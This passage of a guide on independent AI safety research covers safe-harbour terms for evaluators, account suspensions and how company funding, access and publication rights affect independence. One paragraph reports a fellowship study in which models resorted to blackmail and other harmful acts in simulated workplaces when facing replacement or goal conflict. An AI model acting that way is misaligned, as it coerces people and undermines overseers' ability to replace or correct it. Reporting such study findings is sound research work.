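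Developers that sign the EU Code offer something close to a safe harbour, promising not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators for their findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The promise appears in the rules for evaluators the developer has admitted, so it may not cover a researcher with an ordinary API account.

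Until wider protection exists, even a group with written permission should prepare for a mistaken suspension. It can keep the target and the auditor on accounts with different companies, so that one suspension doesn't stop all of its work. It can also save transcripts outside the developer's system.

### When the studied company pays

A company that supports research on itself can influence that research even if nobody asks for a favourable result. It chooses whom to support, and Anthropic's rules for AI for Science leave that choice to the company's sole discretion. It can also influence which questions are studied, as when Anthropic's mentors propose the projects that fellows choose among and develop. Fellows who hope for a job at the company have another reason not to embarrass it.

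How much this matters depends on how easily the group could replace the support. Another funder could replace a $1,000 credit if OpenAI withdrew it, but if OpenAI withdrew access to a model without safeguards, no amount of money would let the group finish. Access therefore gives a company more influence than credits of the same value. A salary gives it a level of influence between the two, because another employer could pay the researcher, but the researcher would personally lose income straight away.

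The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the programme hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams. The timing raised a different worry, that a company could use outside fellows to look committed to safety while cutting work that needs internal access. It is weak evidence of that motive, because a five-month programme takes more than a few hours to prepare. But whatever the motive, fellows without internal access can't replace those teams.

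Refusing the support also has drawbacks. Nobody outside Anthropic could have studied the early version of Opus 4.8 without the company's cooperation, and few small groups could pay $125,000 for four months of one researcher's work. Company-funded research also produces unflattering results. Anthropic reports that in one fellowship project, models from several developers resorted to blackmail and other harmful behaviour in simulated workplaces when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Fellows also contributed to Petri, which outside groups now use to test Anthropic's models.

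This reply is convincing for tools, methods and open models, because other people can check them without trusting whoever paid. It is much weaker for a report that a particular model is safe, especially if only the company's chosen evaluators could examine the model. Readers also see only published work, and about a third of Anthropic's fellows have not published anything from their fellowship. Some have probably not finished, and some projects must have failed, but an outsider can't tell whether any findings went unpublished because they were unwelcome.

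Pooled funds weaken the link between a company and a particular project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. A panel assesses the full applications, but the guidance lets each funder score them by its own criteria. A pool would protect applicants better if companies paid in without seeing or scoring the proposals. Even then, the pool would not give the winners access to a closed model.

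A written right to publish protects the findings, whoever funds the work. The company can ask for time to fix a dangerous flaw or remove a customer's data, and the EU Code's limit of 30 business days is a reasonable starting point for the contract. The company should not have the power to approve the conclusions. OpenAI had that power over METR's report on GPT-5. The right to publish doesn't help if the company has already steered the group away from a sensitive question, so the group should also choose its question and record its plan before it asks for support.

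The simplest way for a group to protect its independence is to take credits from several developers or from a funder with no stake in the result. Often only one company can grant restricted access, so publication rights matter more there. A group has the most bargaining power before it agrees to the work, particularly if the company wants to cite an independent evaluation when it releases the model.
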